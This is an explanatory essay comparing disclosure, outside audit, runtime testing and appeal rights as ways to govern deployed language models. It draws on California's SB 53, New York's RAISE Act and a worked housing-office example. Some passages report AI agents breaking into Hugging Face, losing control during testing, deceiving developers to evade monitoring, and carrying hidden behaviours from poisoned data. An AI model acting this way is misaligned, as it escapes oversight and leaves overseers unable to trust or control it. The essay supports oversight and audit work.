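# Governing deployed language models by outside audit, runtime testing and the right to contest, instead of by disclosure

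## What is governed when a language model is in use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and public bodies use LLMs to summarise documents, sort correspondence, answer questions and draft decisions. Most legislation on LLMs so far requires the companies that train them to publish how they manage risk and what their tests found. Three other approaches apply to a model already in use. Outsiders with access can check the company's claims, someone can test the live system repeatedly, and people harmed by an outcome can challenge it and have it changed. Each approach applies to a different part of the process by which a trained model comes to affect a person.

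### A refusal at a housing office

Suppose a city housing office takes applications from people who have lost their homes. An officer reads each file (the form, interview notes, letters from landlords and doctors) and decides whether the city must house the applicant. The office then starts sending its files to an LLM that a technology company runs on its own servers and charges for by the request. The model briefly summarizes each file and recommends accepting or refusing the application. The officer still decides, but now reads the summary first and, on a busy day, reads little else. One applicant's file contains a hospital letter about a serious illness. The summary omits it, the model recommends refusal, the officer agrees, and the office sends her a refusal letter.

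In England the hospital letter could have decided the case. People whom serious health problems make vulnerable have a "priority need" for housing, as the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Newham (24 018 863)* explains in setting out the law. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints against councils.)

This imaginary office goes further in its use of AI than most real ones. *AI in local government* (2026), a University of Birmingham review of 101 case studies, found that councils mostly use AI for note-taking, transcription and translation. The closest real parallel is the AI Case Workspace, a proof of concept that England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) worked closely with nine local authorities to develop. It drafts a housing plan from an assessment conversation, answers questions about a case and finds similar cases, according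 to MHCLG's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026). Officers had to approve everything it produced. Tools that make recommendations are also being developed. Newham, in east London, has a prototype called Domus that uses an LLM to help pick the 20 households that best fit a vacant temporary home, as Jessel reports in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*. In planning, a prototype by Google DeepMind and the firm Faculty identifies the policies relevant to an application and helps the officer reach a decision. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) stresses that the officer remains the decision maker.

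Three parties matter in the housing example. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the housing office that uses it. The affected person is the claimant, who bears the result even though she never typed anything into the system or agreed to any terms of service.

The EU's AI Act divides these roles slightly differently. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the closest term to "developer" is "provider", which covers anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A housing office that builds its own case tool around a rented model may therefore be the tool's provider as well as its deployer. The list has 68 definitions but none for the affected person, whom it mentions only in defining "AI literacy".

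### The layers of a deployed system

The claimant's file passed through a model and the parts around it. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The main parts in the housing office are as follows.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input text into output | The developer |
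| System prompt | Standing instructions that go in ahead of every file, such as the office's criteria and the length of the summary | The office, within limits that the developer sets |
| Filters | Separate programs that check requests or answers and block or redirect some of them | The developer or the hosting company; the office can add its own |
| Retrieval | A search that fetches documents, such as housing rules or earlier letters, and pastes them into the model's input | The office |
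| Tools | Other software that the model can operate, such as the case database | The office, which grants the access |
| Routing | The rule that settles which model or version answers a request | Usually the developer or the hosting company |

A change to any one of these can change what the officer reads. Filters alone can turn one model into two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Filters can also trigger routing. According to an Anthropic help page, automated checks run on every request to the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1, and a different Claude model may answer a request they block. The user is meant to be able to see that switch.

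Instructions in a prompt are ranked by who gives them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, put OpenAI's own instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. The "developer" is the customer who builds a product on the model, which in the housing example is the deployer. The office can give the model many instructions, but it cannot overrule the company that trained it.

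A hosting company may sit between a model's developer and the customer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how model providers document changes after release, notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same model behaves differently depending on where a customer rents it. Hosts also choose the numerical precision at which they run a model, which can affect its output, and six of the seven hosts in the study did not disclose the precision they used.

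A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. The model name in a customer's settings is often an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the customer doing anything. The Chinese company DeepSeek moved the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months and documented each one. Abraham and Bucknall call it a silent update when a provider changes a system's behaviour without publicly tying the change to a named version and a date. If the housing office uses an alias, the system that summarised the claimant's file in March may no longer exist when someone examines it in June.

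The deployer's choices matter as much to an individual as the developer's. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in, for example, whether the prompt contained worked examples. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the eight set-ups did not all give the same label to 24.3% of the questions. Chance accounts for some of this. When Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the repeats came about five months later and used a model alias. Sorting questions by topic is much less consequential than judging a claim for housing, but two versions of the housing office's prompt could likewise have the same average accuracy and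 lead to wrong decisions about different claimants.

### Four ways to govern it

Disclosure means that a company publishes information about its model, tests or safety practices. A common form is the system card, a document that developers release alongside a new model. The developer prepares the disclosure and selects the evidence, mostly at the time of release, and some statutes now require it to publish. Disclosure has an effect only if somebody reads the document and acts on it. The housing office could compare two system cards and rent the better model, but the claimant can do very little with either card because both describe the model before the office added its own prompt and documents.

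In external assurance, an independent party examines a system or a company against stated criteria and reports how far others may rely on its claims. Each such examination is an audit. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits of the developer's governance, of the model before release, and of each application built on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors much more than the public sees, including model internals, records of training and governance, and interviews with staff. It also proposes deep reviews at intervals, further reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. An auditor can refuse to give a clean report but cannot, as an auditor, order anyone to change a model. The pressure to change it comes from whoever requires the report, such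 as a regulator, an insurer or a government buyer.

The kind of audit matters a great deal to the housing office. Brundage and colleagues aim "upstream", at the few companies that develop the most capable models, because fixing a model improves every product built on it. They leave out organisations that only deploy models, and say that assessments of particular deployments will have to supplement their scheme. Even an excellent audit under that scheme could leave the office's prompt unexamined, whereas an application audit, as Mökander and colleagues describe it, would start with the prompt.

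Runtime behavioural testing means repeatedly measuring what the live system does, either by sending it test prompts or by sampling real use. The housing office might run the same fifty invented files through its system every week and count how many of the hospital letters in them the summaries mention. An officer might also compare a random sample of real summaries with the files. An outsider with an account can test the model too, but only through its inputs and outputs, which is called black-box testing. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) pairs black-box testing with grey-box testing, in which the tester also knows something about who the users are, which rules the institution follows and what could go wrong there.

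A bad result is most useful to a tester who controls one of the layers. The office can rewrite its prompt or switch the system off the same afternoon, whereas an outsider can only report the problem. For that reason, much runtime testing is done by the people who build or run a system, and it need not be independent. MHCLG is building a second tool, Local Transcribe, which turns housing interviews into draft case notes. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) commits the ministry to testing its own tool with continuous automated checks on transcription, summary quality and bias, in place of periodic manual reviews.

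Contestability means that people affected by an AI-influenced outcome can, in practice, challenge it before someone with the power to change it. The claimant acts after the decision, using the evidence of her own case, which includes the reasons in the letter, the file if she can get it, and anything she can add. English homelessness law already provides the outline, though it doesn't mention AI. A council that refuses an applicant must give her full written reasons and tell her that she may ask for a review. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, she has 21 days to ask, and the council has eight weeks to complete a review of a decision on her eligibility or on what it owes her. For the related matter of housing priority, statutory guidance calls for a reviewer senior to the original decision maker, or a panel that excludes that person, as the Ombudsman records in *London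 Borough of Newham (24 000 018)*.

Of the four approaches, only the right to contest can directly overturn the office's refusal to house the claimant, but it may change nothing else. When the reviewer finds the hospital letter, the office houses her. Unless someone asks how the mistake arose, the office also keeps using the prompt that caused the letter to be missed.

### Two kinds of harm

Supporters of these approaches disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Some harms are rare, severe and traceable to the developer, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack or a thief copying the weights. Misuse and information security are two of the four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover, along with unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction to AI. Cyberattacks and thefts like these do not depend on how a housing office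 words its prompt, and a claimant could neither prevent nor usefully appeal against them.

Other harms are smaller but frequent, and arise in one deployment. The lost hospital letter is one of these, though the harm may not be small for her. Such errors are not new. Jessel reports that Newham's prototype was 89.2% accurate in trials, while the council's head of AI put the existing method of staff and spreadsheets at under 60%. So a tool may well reduce the number of mistakes, but it can also give them a common cause. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one. An office that checked one set-up against another would have missed all of these disagreements.

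Pinacho-Davidson distinguishes severity from risk. Severity describes the model's behaviour in general, such as how easily a user can get dangerous instructions from it. Risk arises only when that behaviour meets particular users, records and procedures. Giving dangerous instructions in answer to an ordinary question is a severe flaw, more severe than giving them only after an elaborate trick, but it may matter little in an office where only housing officers use the model. Skipping attachments in long files would be low in severity but the main risk in that office. Pinacho-Davidson concludes that scrutiny should move to the application, partly because customers who rent a model cannot make its developer disclose information about it. Mökander and colleagues reject the choice between scrutinising the model and scrutinising the application, since some problems, such as the sourcing of training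 data, are best dealt with upstream. Their position fits the housing case better because the fault there could lie in the weights, the prompt or both.

The law sometimes groups the two kinds together. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure, but also breaches of Union law that protects fundamental rights. A wrongful refusal might qualify on the last ground.

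### Four points in dispute

People who agree about the harm still disagree about the remedies, including whether the public can rely on auditors. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, concede that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They also want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

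A different doubt about tests is whether they describe the system in real use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests reach only observable outputs and so cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. This objection is serious where the feared harm is rare and severe, but much weaker when the question is whether a summary mentions a hospital letter. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) is more relevant to the housing office. It found that none of eleven benchmarks scored whether an answer helps its user to check it, which is the help the officer needed.

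The dispute over contestability is whether appeals reach the people who are harmed. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that AI support could turn the homelessness procedure into "an empty formality". Some people may be unable to complain about a model because they never learn it was used. The UK Home Office uses LLM tools to summarise asylum interviews and, according to the campaign group Open Rights Group, has said it will not tell the people affected.

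The remaining dispute is whether outside audit, runtime testing or the right to contest can work without disclosure. An auditor needs to know what the company has claimed, a tester needs to know which version of the model produced an answer, and the claimant needs to know that a model processed her file. Each might get these facts privately, through a contract, an inspection or a request for the file, or might need someone to publish them first.

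## The case for disclosure, and what published documents cannot show

A disclosure law requires a company to write down how it manages risk, publish the result and keep to what it wrote. It does not tell the company how to build a model, and it seldom stops the company from selling one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, works this way and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It is the milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch", which is a large part of its appeal to supporters.

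### Why start with disclosure

Governments know much less about the most capable models than the companies that build them, and the models change quickly. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the result an "evidence dilemma". Legislatures may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto.

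People can accept this argument without believing that disclosure is enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

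Disclosure also costs developers and the state little. The California legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer can comply by adding the required information to a system card it already planned to release. For the state, hiring people to read documents costs less than running a laboratory to test models.

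The law also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The act's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is small for a large developer, which the act defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million, because a violation costs it at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act's protection for employees who report violations may matter more than the fine, since outsiders can seldom tell that a statement is false.

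Published documents let outsiders check a company's actions against its own statements. Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Both the framework and the rating were public, so an outside group could check the release against them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

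A bigger case, California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, shows that a company can be sued over misleading safety claims without SB 53. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. It follows an attack in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. Its caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. SB 53 adds a requirement that large developers make claims about their safety practices, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing.

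### What companies must publish, and to whom

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Whenever a developer releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the protection of weights against theft, and the use of outside evaluators.

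All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack that no human meaningfully supervises, or expert-level help with a biological weapon. An LLM that loses hospital letters in a housing office falls far below this threshold, and none of the documents SB 53 requires would mention the failure.

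New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of the wording of California's SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text differs from SB 53 mainly in what the state receives and how soon (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

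| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| On the company's website | Safety framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | The same, but the framework must go into detail |
| To the state in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, by default every three months | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
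| Critical safety incidents | To the state within 15 days of discovery | To the state within 72 hours of establishing, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois has enacted a third law of this family, which also contains a duty to commission audits.

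In the EU, most of the documentation goes to officials and business customers. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, but they need to publish summaries only if this helps assess or reduce the risks. A housing office in an EU country that built its own tool on a rented model would therefore receive information about the model that housing applicants would not.

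### How much companies publish

The best measure of disclosure across the industry dates from just before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly shows what companies chose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale. Its indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the evidence on the other six.

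The average score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Part of the drop may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But most of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 also fell, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

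Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. SB 53 does not require them to disclose any of this. They disclosed more about safety tests, which they commonly publish, though often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which can inflate scores as seeing an exam in advance does.

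Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. One plausible reason is that business customers read documentation before they sign a contract and can choose another supplier.

### Readers who can act, and readers who cannot

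Buyers of that sort are central to the classic theory of disclosure. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied rules such as those requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Under such rules, which they call "targeted transparency", the government makes an organisation publish particular facts so that readers' choices will push it to behave better. In their account, this works only when the facts reach people at the moment of choice in a form they can use, and when the organisation notices those choices and responds. For example, a diner who sees a C in the window can choose another restaurant.

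In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against relying on disclosure alone, because looking inside a system doesn't by itself give people an understanding of it or the power to change it.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) finds that this problem is worse with LLMs than with most technologies. It reviews the evidence on models whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the training pipeline. With open-source software, users can read the code, rebuild the program from it and compare the result with the version on offer. They can't read an LLM's weights in that way, and the training data is too large to inspect properly, even though a few poisoned documents in it can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. They also can't rebuild the model to compare, because training twice on the same data with the same method gives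 different weights, and very few organisations could afford to try. Publication does allow more checks. Users can search the data for test questions, probe the weights or repeat part of the training. But they still have to trust the developer to a significant degree, and a system card gives them far less to check than a fully open model does.

The usual reply is that ordinary people don't have to read the documents themselves, because regulators, journalists, rival companies and watchdog groups can read them on their behalf. A watchdog group made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have policymakers in mind as the main readers, so their case for SB 53 doesn't depend on the public reading safety frameworks. This is a good answer for harms that start with the developer, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it doesn't help the housing claimant,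 whose case no system card covers.

### What the public does not get to see

For professional readers, the problem is that the public documents leave out a good deal. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the act exempts both from public records requests. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

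Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Zingg and colleagues found that open data, pipelines and especially weights can help attackers, and that developers have no cheap and robust way to repair a model after someone finds a weakness. But SB 53 also limits secrecy. A company that redacts a document must describe what sort of information it removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and must keep the original for five years. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregate form.

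Supporters add that officials with the right expertise can read what the public cannot. But SB 53 gives those officials rather little to read, since the filings on internal use are summaries. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they took part, but the act does not require it to give them any particular access. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. So far the law has done more for "trust" than for "verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

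Part of the difficulty is that the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the allegation is right, even an investigator with legal powers received mostly what the company had chosen to publish.

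New York may do better. Its act places a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for the office's running costs, and lets it consider further reporting requirements by regulation. How much the office learns will depend on its staff and the rules it writes.

### Which model the tests describe

Even an expert reader with the complete document needs to know that the model it describes is the one on sale. The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, measures how far an outsider can verify this.

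The study uses 29 questions to score the public record of nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and particular versions. They also cover whether a company's chatbot runs the same model as its API (the interface through which other software uses a model), whether users can reproduce results, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. Four further questions apply to seven hosting companies. One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified each score. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched again for a counterexample.

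The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The totals matter less than the point at which it is no longer possible to trace a safety test to a deployed model.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
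| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the company tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies do publish serious tests. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for several variants. It calls the tested models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers snapshots with dated names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced which score. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a specific released model. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. But some of the card's figures for dangerous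 capabilities are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result doesn't describe the released product.

Eight of the nine companies keep a change log, but they use it mostly to announce new models and prices, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies with a consumer chatbot discloses which snapshot it runs, so a regulator who tests the chatbot can't assume that a business customer gets the same behaviour through the API. A host may also keep listing a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days longer.

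The zero in the last row depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. Abraham and Bucknall's definition requires that an outsider be able to trace an answer from the API to the right evaluation using only public information, and a customer of Claude Opus 4.7 can very nearly do that. When scoring, they also required a public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in service matched those in the test, which no company offers. Under the definition alone, Anthropic might get a point, but the other eight companies would still fail because none names the snapshot it tested.

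The scorecard also has acknowledged limits. A single rater did the scoring, so some judgements may be idiosyncratic, and nobody has yet tested whether a second rater would agree. Meta's API was partly closed to newcomers during the study, which may have lowered its score. The paper also gives the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as both three and four. Most importantly, the scorecard measures only what companies publish. It did not examine weights, system prompts or routing, so a low score is not evidence that a company served a different model from the one it tested. A low score does show that the public documents would not reveal such a substitution.

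A supporter of disclosure can fairly reply that these are faults in the documents, and that better documents would fix most of them. Anthropic already names the snapshot it tests. One host, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another, Replicate, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different code. These practices don't look expensive, and a legislature could require them.

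SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" model, and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. A company might reasonably conclude that a new filter or system prompt doesn't count, though either could change what a housing officer reads. Abraham and Bucknall say the European rules also use terms such as "material" change without clearly defining them, and propose measurable triggers for new disclosures and tests instead.

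With better labels, the housing office could rent the snapshot that the developer had tested. It would still have to trust the developer's claim that the servers ran that snapshot with the filters that the card described. Zingg and colleagues point out that the customer of a closed model can check this only through the model's behaviour, for example by repeating published tests or looking for signs that another model is answering.

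## The case for external assurance: what an audit of a language model requires

A housing office can't look inside a developer's servers to see which snapshot and filters are running, but someone else could look on its behalf. Investors can't inspect a company's contracts and bank statements either, so an auditor inspects them in confidence and publishes an opinion on the accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar profession to audit the developers of the most capable models. Their central argument is that outsiders can rely on a confidential fact only if an independent expert has seen it.

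Stricter disclosure laws would not remove the need for outside audits. Some details, such as exactly how a filter works, could help attackers if published. Some models never reach the public, since a developer may use a model only internally or offer selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. Even the facts a company can safely publish often take expertise to interpret.

Another reason for outside audits is that the staff who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to release it, and managers may press them to narrow their tests or approve the model early. If nobody checks safety claims, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less. An audit would help customers tell the two apart, and they could share its results instead of each paying for an investigation. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do the audits under public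 supervision, because most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models.

### An audit, step by step

An auditor can verify a developer's claim that the model it serves is the snapshot it tested, running behind the filters described in its system card, because this is a specific statement of fact. Judging whether the filters are good enough is harder and requires criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence. Regulations, international standards and the company's own policies supply some, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted set with enough detail. Without criteria, an auditor can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. One safeguard is to register the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts.

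The auditor and the company then agree on a scope, meaning the models, products and risks that the audit will cover. A narrow scope can lead to a true but misleading conclusion. For example, an auditor might approve the company's main product and miss an internal model with far more permissions. Tests of a model on its own may not reveal what it does once it can operate other software, and a public service can be well protected even if the servers that store the weights are not. The auditor therefore needs the freedom to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.

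To check the claim about the snapshot, the auditor needs access to the tested model, the live service, the filters and the records of what the company deployed and when. The company has good reason to worry about giving this access, since its weights are valuable and the auditor may work for a competitor too. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions that companies already take during mergers, such as having auditors work on the premises and letting only a few of them see the most sensitive material. Software can also let an auditor run tests without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

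With access, the auditor can collect evidence directly instead of accepting the company's written assurances. The auditor might rerun a sample of the published tests, compare the live model's answers with those of the tested snapshot, and interview the people who approved the release. The company must not keep the auditor's test questions or train on them, because the model would then do better on those questions without being any safer. The auditor must also document the work well enough for another auditor to repeat it.

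The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. It might explain, for example, that an unfamiliar filter the auditor found was a trial for one customer. Without this review, a misunderstanding could damage the company's reputation, but a company with too much influence over the review could negotiate the removal of an unfavorable finding. Brundage and colleagues want the company to comment only at fixed points, the auditor to record the company's objections, and an arbitrator to settle any remaining disputes.

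The final report gives the conclusion, the reasons for it, any reservations, and how much confidence the evidence supports. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full report. The public gets a summary, which the company can write if the auditor confirms it is fair. A good summary states what the auditor did not examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is sound, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and so has an interest in strict standards for them.

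An audit's conclusion also needs an expiry rule, because a new filter could make it wrong within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or go under review when one of them changes. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which can take actions through other software. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, system prompt, retrieval source or group of users. AIUC suggests re-examining only the parts that a change affects, which would keep costs down. But the list sets no minimum size for a change, so on a strict reading the auditor would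 have to come back after every edit to a prompt.

### Why testing from outside is not enough

How much an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several types. Black-box access is limited to the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. (Pinacho-Davidson uses "grey-box" differently, for testing that adds knowledge of the institution and its users.) White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

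Black-box access, which lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, is too little for an audit. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. If one odd phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, tests that leave the phrase out won't reveal it. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so search for failures much more efficiently.

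Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filtered system refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether the model would have refused without the filter. Further training can also bring out abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. Auditors who tested only the guarded version would therefore learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

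Finally, a black-box test can reveal a fault without showing its cause. If the housing office's summary omits a hospital letter, the auditor could ask the model why, but language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their decisions. AIUC makes a similar point and recommends instead keeping records of the documents the system retrieved, the software it used, its output, and any human approval. Those records could show whether the letter ever reached the model.

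According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but their own paper surveys techniques and doesn't test whether auditors with more access find more faults. Still, an auditor with white-box access can run every black-box test and many others, so the extra access can only help the audit. The stronger objection is the risk of leaks. To reduce it, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the company's model without letting them copy the weights.

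The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. To find out how often a model's summaries leave out hospital letters, an auditor needs only a good set of files and a user account. To test a claim that a model has no dangerous abilities under any circumstances, an auditor needs far more access.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turn this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

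| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
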